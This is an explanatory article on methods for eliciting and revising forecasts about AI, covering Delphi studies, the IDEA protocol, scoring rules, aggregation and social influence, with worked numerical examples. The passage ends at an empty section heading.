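# Eliciting and Revising Forecasts about AI: Delphi Studies, Scenario Exercises and Audience Votes

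## What does it mean to elicit a forecast about AI, and to revise it?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. Some forecasters extend a measured trend, while many others judge from what they know and believe. Elicitation is a set procedure for getting these judgments in a usable form, such as a probability, a date or a range. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on estimating AI risks, treats combining several experts' judgments as part of elicitation. Revision means changing one's own earlier forecast, for whatever reason.

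Organisers who want people to reconsider their forecasts mostly use one of three kinds of method. Repeated anonymous surveys, the best known of which is the Delphi study, collect participants' numbers and reasons before and after they see a summary of the group's answers. Scenarios and exercises, in which people follow or act out a described course of events, produce an account of how one event might lead to another, with or without a probability. Votes, usually held at a debate or conference, count how many people in one audience choose each of the answers offered.

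### Why judgment carries so much of the weight

A meteorologist who forecasts rain can consult thousands of earlier days with similar pressure and wind, and learns by the next evening whether the forecast was right. Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have neither advantage. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The review, which language models largely drafted and the human authors checked for the research organisation RAND, notes that AGI had not yet arrived, so nobody had a track record of forecasting it. It also cites an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from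 earlier predictions that had already failed.

Many of the outcomes are also decades away, too far off for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. Some people have a good record on short-range, well-specified questions, but Sarma and colleagues warn that this skill may not carry over to long-range, vaguely defined ones.

One remedy would be to track scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and extend the curve. But benchmarks become less useful as the leading models' scores converge. On MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, close to the 90% or so that human experts score, and many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each of 60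 benchmarks with the noise in the measurement. On 29 of them, the top models' scores were so close that they could hardly be used to rank the models. Among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was already 42.9%. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) attributes this to models solving the easy items first, which leaves fewer and fewer items that separate one model from another. A forecast tied to such a score may therefore come true without helping to answer the larger question.

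Mathematical models of AI progress also depend on judgment, because people have to supply the inputs. One influential approach compares the computing power available for AI with the computing capacity of the human brain, and Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's capacity span orders of magnitude. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* thought that meaningful estimates of risk require experts who know both the relevant field and the state of AI development, and that such experts are rare.

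### The forms a forecast can take

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a fixed time, such as 30% by 2045. A quantile forecast fixes the probability instead and gives the value below which the truth will fall with that probability. If a forecaster gives the event a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2046 and a 90% chance by 2080, those years are her 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. A date forecast is a single year. Unless the organiser specifies a probability, that year could be the earliest plausible one, the most likely one, or the one by which the event has a 50% chance of happening.

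The form of the question changes the answer, although a coherent forecaster could in principle translate any of these forms into the others. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. One question concerned when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents were given years and supplied probabilities; their median answers were 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. The other half were given probabilities and supplied years, and their median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. An organiser who switched forms between rounds would therefore record a large revision even if nobody had changed their mind.

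The wording of the event matters at least as much. In the same survey, the median year for a 50% chance was 20 years away when the question was about machines able to do every task, but 70 years away when it was about machines able to carry out every occupation. It is hard to see how machines that do every task better could fail at an occupation.

An aggregate forecast is one forecast computed from many, usually their mean or median. The two can differ greatly. For that same question about occupations, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years, because dates have no upper limit and a few respondents gave extremely late ones. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so a few extreme answers can't inflate their mean this much, but differences between very small probabilities barely change it. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasters at 1% and 10%, whose mean is 5.5%. If the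 first drops to 0.1%, a tenfold change, the mean falls only to 5.05%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead would lower the aggregate from about 3.2% to 1.0%, which is an improvement only if the first forecaster's 0.1% should be taken seriously. Adamczewski prefers the median for its convenience and rates his confidence that it is the better choice as "very low".

Any single aggregate also hides disagreement. In his combined analysis of tasks and occupations, the median expert gave full automation by 2048 a 20% chance, and the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

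### Scoring a forecast and its revision

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, which takes its name from Glenn Brier, who wrote about the verification of such forecasts in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

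A lower Brier score is better. If a forecaster revises her forecast from 60% to 80% and the event happens, her score falls from (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, so the revision has helped. If the event does not happen, her score rises from 0.36 to 0.64.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster was wise to revise, so judging her habit of revision takes many questions. If events of this sort happen 70% of the time, for example, forecasts of 60% and 80% are both ten points off, and over many such events both have an average Brier score of 0.22.

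Asking many questions also makes it possible to check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives fifty events an 80% chance each, about forty should occur. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, for example by answering 30% to every question in a set where 30% of the events happen. Her average Brier score would be 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by always answering 50%.

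### Four causes of revision

Scores can show that a revision helped, but not what caused it. A forecaster may revise because she has seen other people's answers. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) describes this influence with a formula in which the second answer is a weighted average of the person's own first answer and the group's median. The weight on her own answer is the share of the group that she believes to be less accurate than she is. In a group of ten, someone who believes four others are less accurate gives her own answer a weight of 0.4, so if she first said 20 and the median was 40, she moves to 32. The formula uses no facts about the subject being estimated. Other people's apparent confidence can also matter. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* describes two experiments in which participants relied most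 on the confidence of others when their own was low, although they knew nothing about how accurate those others were.

Hearing an argument is a separate cause of revision, because the listener may learn a new fact or inference. A colleague may point out that the question covers only systems on public sale, or that a promising result came from a flawed test. A good argument can move someone away from the group's median, which seeing the median alone cannot do.

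Forecasters may revise their estimates when new evidence arrives from outside the procedure. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, which Sarma and colleagues consider a healthy response to evidence. Changes in survey results are harder to interpret. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey of AI researchers and 2047 in the 2023 survey, but unless the same people answered both, the difference reflects both revised forecasts and a change in who replied.

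Working through a scenario can change a forecast even if the forecaster learns no new facts and consults no one else. For example, a forecaster gives an 80% chance that some profession will be automated by 2035. When asked to write down how it would happen, she lists five steps and gives each a 90% chance if the earlier ones have occurred. The chance of all five is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The exercise exposes an inconsistency between her estimates for the steps and her original forecast. It could also mislead her, because a detailed story can make an outcome seem more likely than it is.

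Real procedures mix these causes. In the group sessions that Gürçay, Mellers and Baron ran, participants saw a table of one another's estimates while exchanging arguments in a chat, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributed. In studies of AI, when weeks pass between rounds, a notable new model may also appear in the interval and change everyone's forecasts.

### Agreement, confidence and accuracy

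Procedures differ in whether they aim for agreement, which matters because a group can agree on a wrong answer. In OTexts' textbook account, *The Delphi method*, the rounds continue until the spread of answers has shrunk to a satisfactory level. Under the protocol in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts discuss their first estimates but need not change them or reach consensus.

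Suppose five people forecast what the top score on a new benchmark will be at the end of the year, and the score turns out to be 70 percent. After the first round, each person learns the group's mean and revises their forecast towards it.

| | First answers | Revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five forecasts | 20, 30, 40, 50, 80 | 40, 42, 44, 46, 48 |
| Mean | 44 | 44 |
| Spread (variance) | 424 | 8 |
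| Average squared error of the individuals | 1,100 | 684 |
| Squared error of the mean | 676 | 676 |

The five forecasters now agree closely, but their mean is exactly as wrong as before. The true value was within the range of their first answers and is now well outside the range. The forecaster who said 80 was originally the most accurate, and she more than doubled her error by moving to 48. All five may well feel more confident because the others' answers are so close to their own.

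The last three rows are related by an identity called the diversity prediction theorem: the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. If the forecasts move closer to their mean without changing it, the average squared error and the variance fall by the same amount, so the mean is no more accurate than before.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) measured agreement, confidence and error separately in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. Their 144 participants, in groups of twelve, answered each factual question five times and rated their confidence after the first and last answers. When participants could see other people's estimates, the spread of estimates shrank sharply and confidence rose, but the group's error did not fall significantly. Gürçay and colleagues dispute the finding about accuracy,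 which they could do only because both teams had recorded error separately from agreement and confidence.

### What a fair test of revision needs

A fair test of revision needs first and final forecasts from the same people. Experts tend to drop out between rounds, and if the least accurate leave, the final aggregate improves even if nobody revises a forecast. The test also needs known outcomes. Lorenz and colleagues used questions about Swiss geography and crime statistics, whose answers they could look up. Researchers who want to test forecasts about AI have to use events that resolve within months or a few years, and then argue that the result extends to more distant ones.

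The final forecasts must then beat a simple average of the first answers. In the table above, the average individual error falls by 38% to 684 in the second round, but averaging the first answers would have given an error of 676 without a second round. It also helps to add a control group whose members answer again without feedback, as both experiments did, since people sometimes change an answer just because they are asked twice.

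The organiser should also say beforehand which average will be used to judge the revision. In the example, the five forecasters' mean got no closer to the truth, but their median moved a little closer, from 40 to 44. The mean and median can differ far more when answers are skewed. When Lorenz and colleagues asked for the population density of Switzerland, which was 184 people per square kilometre, the median of the first answers was 130 and the mean was 2,644, so almost any second round would look like an improvement if judged by the mean.

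## How is a Delphi study of AI run?

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features of the Delphi method. First, panel members don't learn who gave which answer. Second, the organisers give the panel controlled feedback between rounds, usually a statistical summary. Third, they report the group's opinion as a statistic, such as a median, so the panel doesn't have to agree on a joint statement.

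### From choosing the panel to the final number

The organisers first choose the panel. OTexts suggests between 5 and 20 experts of differing backgrounds, but panels for AI studies have ranged from a dozen people to several hundred. Members answer by questionnaire and never meet, so they can live anywhere and no senior colleague can dominate the discussion. Deciding who counts as an expert is harder. A question about AI and employment, for example, needs both machine-learning engineers, who know how to train a model, and economists, who know how firms adopt new machinery.

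The organisers then write the questions. If they want to score the answers later, each question has to name an event, a deadline and the source they will use to settle it. "Will official statistics show fewer radiologists working in the United States in 2030 than in 2025?" meets these requirements, although it is narrower than "Will AI replace radiologists?", which meets none of them. Some organisers consult experts before drafting any questions. The research company Ipsos began a Delphi study of AI and skills for the British government in February 2024 with 22 hour-long interviews of AI specialists.

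In the first round each panellist answers alone and gives reasons. Suppose the question is whether any G7 country will require a government licence to train the largest AI models by the end of 2030, and seven panellists give these probabilities:

5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 70%

The organisers calculate the median, 20%, and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers and here runs from 10% to 40%. They report both to the panel. Two panellists, at 5% and 70%, are outside the range. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a procedure in which the organisers invite such panellists to defend or reconsider their answers. Quartiles can be computed in several ways, and a common spreadsheet function would put the top of the range at 35%, so the panellist at 40% would also have to explain her answer.

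The panellists' reasons matter as much as their numbers. The panellist at 70% may argue that one serious accident would force a government to act. The one at 5% may reply that a law passed in 2029 would probably not be in force by the end of 2030, and that the question uses the word "require". The organisers share both arguments anonymously with the panel, and everyone answers again.

Suppose the second answers are 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 60%. The median is still 20%, but the interquartile range has narrowed to 10–30%. The organisers now need a stopping rule, which could be to stop when the answers are close enough together, when they have stopped changing, or after a number of rounds fixed in advance. The choice matters most for a divided panel. If four people stay at 10% and three at 70%, their answers are stable but far from consensus, and further rounds would only pressure the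 minority to give in. OTexts considers two or three rounds usually sufficient and warns that experts may drop out if there are more.

Finally, the organisers combine the answers into an aggregate forecast. Most weight everyone equally, although Helmer-Hirschberg mentions giving some opinions more weight. The seven first-round answers have a mean of about 26%, pulled up by the single answer of 70%, while the median is 20% and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 21%. After the second round the mean falls to about 24% but the median stays at 20%, so the panel appears to have become more sceptical only if the organiser reports means.

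### RAND's bombing study and its long-range forecasts

Delphi grew out of work at RAND around 1950, when RAND did most of its research for the US Air Force. An earlier RAND project had combined the published forecasts of horse-racing tipsters, which anyone could check within a day, but military planners had no such test for forecasts on the questions that worried them most.

Dalkey and Helmer, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe an experiment that sought the most reliable consensus of a group of experts through a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback. The paper appeared in 1963, more than a decade after the experiment, because the subject was secret. Seven experts took the position of a Soviet planner choosing American industrial targets, and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a given amount.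 They answered five questionnaires. Their first estimates ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. Their final estimates, after the organisers' corrections, ranged from 167 to 360, so a hundredfold disagreement had shrunk to about a twofold one. The experts had revised their estimates substantially and learnt from one another which factors they had left out. The final estimates have never been tested, so nobody knows whether they were accurate.

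Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer applied the method to the future in general in their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They recruited 82 people for six panels, one of them on automation. That panel expected robots to be in wide use for household and other menial services by the late 1980s. It also expected that a machine able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150 would arrive around 1990. Gordon and Helmer specified that to "understand" the test, the machine had to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams.

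Neither forecast came true on time. In 1990, no machine could read an unfamiliar test paper, let alone excel at it. Language models that accept both text and images can now attempt such tests, about three decades later than the panel expected, though a high score is hard to interpret because the same items may have been in the model's training data. Because the forecast came with a definition, we can tell that it was too early, which we can't do for most statements about "thinking machines" from the 1960s.

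### Retrospective checks in Japan

Two missed dates are too few to judge the method by. The best-known attempt to check a large number of Delphi forecasts comes from Japan, where the government has run a national survey of future technology about every five years since 1971. Its National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) later took over the surveys. Thousands of specialists answer questions on hundreds of topics, giving a forecast year for most of them. They then see the group's results and answer again.

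About twenty years after the first survey, the Japanese researchers had specialists in each field judge whether its topics had been fully realised, partly realised or not realised. The specialists judged somewhat under 30% to be fully realised and roughly two-thirds to be at least partly realised.

If we read a forecast year as the year by which a topic had an even chance of arriving, about half of the topics should have arrived by their forecast years. The panel looks too optimistic on the strict count but, if anything, cautious on the generous one. Which is right depends on what "partly" covers. For a topic such as "practical machine translation of technical documents", judges in 1991 could have looked at the same working systems, which needed heavy correction, and disagreed about whether the topic was partly realised or a failure. The judges also came from the fields they were judging,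 and a count taken after twenty years can't show whether a topic arrived in its forecast year or long afterwards.

A realisation rate also has no comparison group, and organisers can raise it by choosing easy topics. To credit Delphi with the result, we would need to know how well the first-round medians or a simple extrapolation of trends did on the same topics. So the Japanese checks show that large panels of specialists can anticipate a good share of technical developments over two decades, but they do not show what the second round added.

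### The IDEA protocol

Mark Burgman and colleagues in Australia developed a newer procedure, the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which keeps the two rounds but does not seek consensus. Experts first investigate the question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers under code names and discuss them with a facilitator, in person, by telephone or in writing. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these estimates, usually by taking the mean. Researchers building models of AI-assisted cyberattacks have adopted the protocol.

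For a quantity, such as the number of serious AI incidents that a regulator will record next year, the organisers ask each expert for four things in order:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best guess
4. how confident the expert is that the true value is between the lowest and the highest.

The best guess comes third because people who state it first tend to stay close to it when they set the limits. The fourth answer is there because experts mean different things by "plausible". One may offer a range that she trusts 60% of the time and another a range that he trusts 90% of the time, and the organisers can't compare them directly. They therefore stretch or shrink every range to a common level of confidence, often 80%:

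adjusted lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 80 ÷ stated confidence

adjusted highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 80 ÷ stated confidence

Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 40 incidents, a highest of 200, a best guess of 100 and a confidence of 60%. Adjusted to 80% confidence, her range runs from 100 − 60 × 80/60 = 20 to 100 + 100 × 80/60, or about 233. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that confidence grows in proportion to the width of the range. This can produce impossible values, such as a negative number of incidents, which the organisers have to trim. The adjustment lets them check calibration later, because over many questions the adjusted ranges should contain the true value about 80% of the time. When the question asks for a probability, the organisers usually don't ask for a confidence, because no single outcome can show whether a probability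 was within a stated range.

The main difference from classic Delphi is that panellists talk to each other. In the licensing example, the panellist at 70% would reply directly to the objection about laws not yet in force, and the two could find out within minutes whether they disagreed about politics or about the wording. Under classic Delphi, that exchange would take two more questionnaires. OTexts describes a similar variant called "estimate-talk-estimate" and says that the loudest person may sway the others. The IDEA protocol uses a facilitator and private final estimates to try to limit this. Nobody has to justify being outside the range, because the organisers ask everyone for reasons and don't have to continue the exercise until the answers agree.

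### Delphi studies of AI

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a three-round study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks of AI, from toxic content to weapons development. The rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research or policy. The team invited 826 people from its own database and on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others applied through a public form or came through professional networks. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, except in one question about their top three concerns. As a result, 163 experts rated the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 rated environmental harm.

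For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Each expert did this twice, once for each of two policy scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The answers are therefore conditional forecasts, which assume that something else has happened.

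Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average was 21.5%. In the second scenario, with pragmatic mitigations, that average fell to 12%, and all but five of the risks were at 10% or less, though none fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues caution that they described this scenario in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined a voluntary code and another a strict licensing regime.

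In later rounds, participants received unusually detailed feedback: histograms of the group's ratings and a summary written by a language model, with the other experts' full comments below it. The organisers also pre-filled each person's earlier answers. This saved effort but made keeping a rating the easiest option, so an unchanged answer could reflect either a considered view or fatigue.

Of the experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The article does not report how far their ratings moved from one round to the next, or how the 58 who left differed from those who stayed. Anyone who wants to know whether feedback changed the experts' minds would have to start with the team's public data.

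Saeri and colleagues defined consensus only for two other sets of ratings, in which experts scored from 1 to 5 how vulnerable various groups and industries were to each risk and how responsible various groups were for addressing it. At least 90% of the ratings had to be within one point of the median. According to the article, more than 60% also had to be exactly on the median, but the supplement puts this threshold at more than 50%. Suppose 100 experts rate a group's vulnerability, and 55 choose 4, 20 choose 3, 20 choose 5 and 5 choose 2. The median is 4, and 95% of the ratings are within one point of it but only 55% are exactly on it, so they meet the supplement's definition of consensus but not the article's.

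The rule also makes consensus more likely for extreme ratings. Experts reached consensus in 81% of cases with a median of 5, "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues take this to mean that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable, but part of the difference comes from the rule itself. The median on a five-point scale can be 5 only if more than half the experts chose 5, which automatically meets the supplement's second condition, whereas it can be 3 even if hardly anyone chose 3.

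These forecasts would be hard to score in 2030. The estimates of catastrophic harm would be the easiest to score, because they have a deadline and some numerical thresholds. An assessor would still have to decide which scenario the world had followed, and whether AI had caused a given loss. The scale also omits losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" begins. Assessors would disagree about whether other thresholds, such as "authoritarian lock-in", had been met. Even if the outcomes were clear, the 24 risks would be a poor test of calibration because they are connected, so one disaster could count as a catastrophe under several of them. The ratings of vulnerability and responsibility can't be scored, because there is no outcome to compare them with.

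*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 Policy Delphi with European experts on AI regulation. The Policy Delphi is a variant from around 1970, designed to bring out disagreements about policy and the assumptions behind them. The organisers invited 203 people and received 22 responses in the first round and 19 in the second. Only 12 people answered both rounds, as ten dropped out after the first and the organisers let seven newcomers into the second. The second questionnaire was mostly about new policy options and referred to the earlier findings in general terms, so participants did not revise their first answers, and by a strict definition the study was two linked surveys.

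The participants judged how probable various developments were, and Ojanen and colleagues found that they thought the most desirable ones, such as a greater say for citizens, less likely to happen. They answered on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". To compute a Brier score, someone would first have to decide whether "likely" means 60% or 85%. One statement, that new mechanisms such as citizen panels "will be established in the EU", had no date, so it could remain unresolved forever.

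*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports a Delphi study that asked experts on forecasting what researchers in the field should work on. Of 32 people invited, 15 answered four open questions, including which questions and methods researchers should prioritise. The organisers merged duplicate answers, grouped the rest and sent them back for comment. In the final round, 12 people rated each item from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility. The items rated highly included ways to validate forecasts before they have fully resolved, ways to make forecasts useful for decisions, and the quality of the measures of AI performance. These are priorities rather than forecasts, so they can't be scored for accuracy. Participants rated the items only once, so the study can't show whether feedback changed any ratings, although it may well have changed how people understood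 the questions.

In 2025, Alon and colleagues reviewed 13 Delphi studies of AI. Ojanen and colleagues cite that review and write that few such studies cover AI governance in detail, and that most concern particular sectors such as healthcare, education and manufacturing. Of the three AI studies described above, only the one by Saeri and colleagues asked for numerical probabilities with a deadline, and those need a lot of interpretation before they can be scored. The 1964 RAND panel produced more forecasts that can be checked.

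### Objections, and what Delphi's defenders reply

RAND, which invented Delphi, also published the most severe attack on it. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged the method by the standards of social experiments and test design, and concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He accepted that it might help people think informally about a subject, but wanted rigorous questionnaires and experiments to replace it for anything else. *Delphi Critique*, the book version of his report, adds that organisers were presenting raw opinion as systematic prediction.

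Defenders answered within a year. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies had been badly run, but argued that Sackman had mistaken poor applications for faults in the method. Joseph Coates argued that Delphi is valuable because it makes participants think harder and question their assumptions, which does not require a reliable consensus. If Coates is right, nobody should quote a Delphi median as a forecast. Anyone who does quote one must rely on Goldschmidt's defence, which needs evidence that well-run studies predict better than simpler methods. Sackman was right that there was little such evidence in 1974.

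Sackman's specific complaints have also lasted. One is that organisers chose experts unsystematically, in ways nobody could repeat, and that in most cases the opinions of experts and laymen were indistinguishable. If so, the effort of recruiting experts is wasted. Saeri and colleagues would reply that only specialists can tell 24 technical risks apart, and they published their entry requirements. They also concede that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues, that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do. Published criteria make a panel repeatable, but not representative or accurate. Asking a group of skilled forecasters the same questions would have shown how much the result depended on who was asked.

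Vague questions are a problem in any survey, but Delphi can hide them, because a panel may converge on a number while its members have different events in mind. Researchers usually look for vague questions in a trial run. Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud as they completed a draft, and as a result raised the threshold for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion. The trial run did not reveal every problem. One of the 24 risks was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient, but the scale of harm did not cover harm to AI systems. Comments showed that experts were answering different questions, so the team left the ratings out of its charts. Without the comments, the ratings would have looked like a low level of concern. An IDEA discussion might have exposed the confusion before anyone settled on a final rating.

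The organisers have a great deal of influence because they choose the questions, merge the comments and decide what each participant sees. Gruetzemacher and colleagues grouped the suggested research questions, put the topics they thought interested the panel most first, and had the panel rate the questions in that order. Using a language model to summarise the comments also affects what participants see, and its omissions may be harder to notice. The best safeguard is to let participants read the full comments, which Saeri and colleagues put below the summary. This works only for people who have time to read them, and an expert with fifteen risks to rate may read only the first paragraph.

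The remaining concern is pressure to conform. *Delphi Critique* describes the outcome of the rounds as manipulated group suggestion instead of real consensus. Defenders usually reply, with some justice, that anonymity removes the fear of contradicting a famous colleague. But an anonymous median can still influence panellists, and the classic rule adds a small penalty for resisting it, because a panellist who stays at 70% must write a justification while one who moves to 40% need not. Organisers can remove the penalty by asking everyone for reasons, as the IDEA protocol does, or by giving up consensus as a goal, as in a Policy Delphi. The median's influence is harder to remove without removing the feedback. Dalkey reported that in most cases opinions converged from round to round, which we would expect whether panellists were learning or giving in. Distinguishing the two requires experiments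 with known answers.

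## Does seeing other people's answers make revised forecasts more accurate?

People who see one another's answers and then revise their own usually become more accurate on average. The group's mean or median improves less reliably, and sometimes gets worse. According to the diversity prediction theorem, the squared error of the group's mean equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the answers, so the mean gets worse if revision reduces the variance more than it reduces the average individual squared error.

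The theorem's proof splits each answer's difference from the truth into two parts: the answer's difference from the group's mean and the mean's difference from the truth. If we square the sum of these parts and average over the group, the cross term vanishes because the differences from the mean add up to zero. The theorem therefore holds for any set of numbers, whether they are experts' answers or guesses.

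Suppose the truth is 10 and three people answer 4, 8 and 15. They then see the median, 8, and some of them move to it.

| | Answers | Mean | Squared error of the mean | Average individual squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 4, 8, 15 | 9 | 1 | 21.7 | 20.7 |
| Only the 4 moves | 8, 8, 15 | 10.3 | 0.1 | 11 | 10.9 |
| Only the 15 moves | 4, 8, 8 | 6.7 | 11.1 | 14.7 | 3.6 |
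| Both move | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The person who moves from 15 to 8 gets closer to the truth. But her high answer was balancing the low one, and without it the group's squared error rises from 1 to 11.1. Revision helps the group when the less accurate people move more, and in the right direction. The first mean is too low by 1, so revisions help if they raise it by less than 2 and hurt if they lower it at all.

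In the last row, everyone has adopted the most accurate member's answer, but the group's squared error has risen from 1 to 4 because that member was off by 2, while the mean of the three original answers was off by only 1.

Pilgrim and Becker (2024) use the identity in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* to show that average individual error rises only if the group's error grows by more than the variance shrinks. If our three people all settled on one number, their average error would fall as long as that number was between about 5.3 and 14.7.

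Pilgrim and Becker then reanalysed six published experiments with 2,236 trials, each with one group answering one question. The variance fell in 90% of the trials and rose in 9%. Where it fell, the change in individual error was better than the change in group error by an average of about 0.64 of the original variance. The identity is arithmetic, so the data had to fit it, but people could have converged less often or by less.

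To explain when the group's mean itself moves, they use a model in which each person's new answer is a weighted average of their own and other people's:

shift in the mean ÷ standard deviation of the first answers = inequality of influence × correlation between influence and first answers

If everyone has equal influence, the right-hand side is zero and the mean doesn't change. If the person who said 4 has half the influence and the others have a quarter each, the mean falls from 9 to 7.75. Whether the group becomes more accurate therefore depends on how much each person influences the others.

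### Conformity and herding

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors gave the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the actors about a third of the time. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) distinguishes two motives for moving towards a group. Under normative influence, people comply to avoid disapproval, and may privately disagree. Under informational influence, they treat other people's answers as evidence. Becker cites a 1955 replication by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, in which some participants could see each other and others were anonymous. Both groups conformed, but the anonymous participants did so significantly less. Anonymity in a Delphi study should therefore reduce conformity but not eliminate it.

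Using other people's answers as evidence is often sensible, so organisers shouldn't want to stop it. Suppose an expert's squared error is 4 on average, and the squared error of the other participants' mean answer is 16. If neither is biased and their errors are independent, the expert can minimise her expected squared error by giving her own answer 80% of the weight and the group's mean 20%, which reduces the error to 3.2. Pilgrim and Becker conclude that even experts should give the group some weight. The benefit is smaller if the expert and the group are wrong for the same reasons.

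Sensible people can be wrong more often as a group if they answer in turn, hearing earlier answers, than if they answer privately. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models of this kind of herding. Suppose each of 25 people has a private hint about a yes-or-no question, and each hint is right 70% of the time. If the first two people say no, the third should also say no, even if her own hint points to yes, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the group uses only two of its 25 hints. If people follow their own hint whenever the evidence is tied, the group herds on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, compared with about 2% for a majority vote of 25 private answers.

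Delphi studies avoid this problem by collecting everyone's first answer before showing any of them. The problem remains on forecasting websites that show newcomers the current median before they answer.

### Dalkey's almanac experiments

*The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (Dalkey, 1969) reports tests that Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND ran using questions with answers they could look up, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 students took part, and they usually saw their group's median and quartiles between rounds. Answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

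Dalkey compared the first and second medians on 220 questions. The median became more accurate on 89 (40%), became less accurate on 51 (23%) and stayed the same on 80. When it changed, it improved 64% of the time, which is unlikely to be chance. The average gain in accuracy was small compared with how far the answers converged. Dalkey compared each group with its own earlier answers, so it's unclear whether the gain came from feedback or from thinking about the question again.

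The median improved because people who kept their first answers tended to have been more accurate to begin with than those who changed theirs. Dalkey called the first group "holdouts" and the second "swingers". When the swingers moved towards the group's median, they pulled it towards the holdouts' answers, and so usually towards the truth. If everyone had moved to the median, it would have stayed where it was.

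Panellists who kept their original answers tended to be more accurate, but Dalkey had not assigned anyone to do this, so the result gives no reason to tell panellists to be stubborn. People kept their answers mostly because they were already near the median, and how far people moved also depended mostly on their distance from it. Being further from the true answer had a weaker, separate association with moving more, which may mean that people who knew less had some sense that they did.

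Some of Dalkey's other results are reasons not to treat a final Delphi median as settled. When the first median was already close to the truth, a second round tended to make it worse. Dalkey suggested skipping the second round for such questions, if organisers could find a way to identify them. Feedback also made close agreement a less reliable sign of accuracy. In the first round, average error grew roughly in proportion to the spread of answers, but after feedback the error was larger for any given spread.

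Dalkey also compared questionnaires with meetings. In one experiment, two groups of five each answered 10 questions by questionnaire and 10 in a meeting. The questionnaire was more accurate on 13 of the 20 questions and the meeting on 7, a difference that could easily be chance. In another, 23 people went through two Delphi rounds, in which 8 medians improved and 4 got worse. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered again. This time 9 medians improved and 8 got worse, so the discussions made little overall difference to accuracy.

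### What the reviews made of Delphi

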